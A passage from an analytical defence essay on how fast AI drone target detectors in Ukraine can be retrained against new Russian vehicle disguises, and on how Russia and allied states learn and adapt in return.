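An enemy could exploit slow approval of updates. If it knows that approval takes 30 days, it could plan to stop using a new disguise before then. According to Ruzic, the Chinese military writer Wang Ronghui has developed a theory in the *PLA Daily* of wearing an opponent down faster than its procedures can respond. Ruzic thinks this theory treats slow Western reviews as an opening, though an article is weak evidence of what China's forces can do.

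### An enemy that also learns

If Ukraine halves its update delay and Russia halves the time it needs to devise a disguise, the detector works for the same share of the time as before. Ukraine gains no advantage from updating faster in this example, but the effort is still worthwhile because the share would otherwise have fallen from 75 to 60 per cent.

Russia does seem to be learning faster. Ryan, who interviewed senior Ukrainian officers, writes that it has "learned to learn" since 2022 and copies quickly where it doesn't innovate. But Schwennesen and colleagues describe Russian innovation as markedly slower than Ukraine's, with much greater production once something works. In one case, Russian procurement officials at first derided a Russian-developed encrypted radio system that later proved effective.

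These accounts are compatible if Russia is slow to accept new ideas but quick to spread proven ones. For disguises, the second ability may matter more. A, the time needed to field a new disguise, includes both finding a pattern that works and putting it on many vehicles. A centralised army could be slow at the first but fast at the second, and it needs only one crew to stumble on a good pattern.

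An enemy can also respond to an update by attacking a different weakness. In spring 2024, Ukrainian units began widely using MILELRS, improved software for a drone's radio receiver that made its control link much harder to jam. Schwennesen and colleagues report that Russia switched to jamming the video link, and later recovered the Ukrainian software to study and use it. Similarly, if a detector were retrained so that paint no longer fooled it, Russia could invest in smoke, nets or decoys, which retraining may not overcome.

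Countries now share battlefield lessons too. SCSP describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a bloc in which all can learn from the experience of one, though the links have limits. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that NATO could fall behind if Russia and China systematically collect battlefield data to train their AI models. An American detector might therefore encounter, on its first day, disguises that Russia has spent years refining in Ukraine, and in that case A is shortest.

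The United States and its allies can use the same mechanism. Once Russia has used a disguise in Ukraine, everyone else can train against it before they have to fight. If the footage reaches them and they update their stored drones, their delay for that disguise is effectively zero. To surprise NATO, Russia would then have to keep its best patterns out of Ukraine and give up whatever protection they offered its trucks there.
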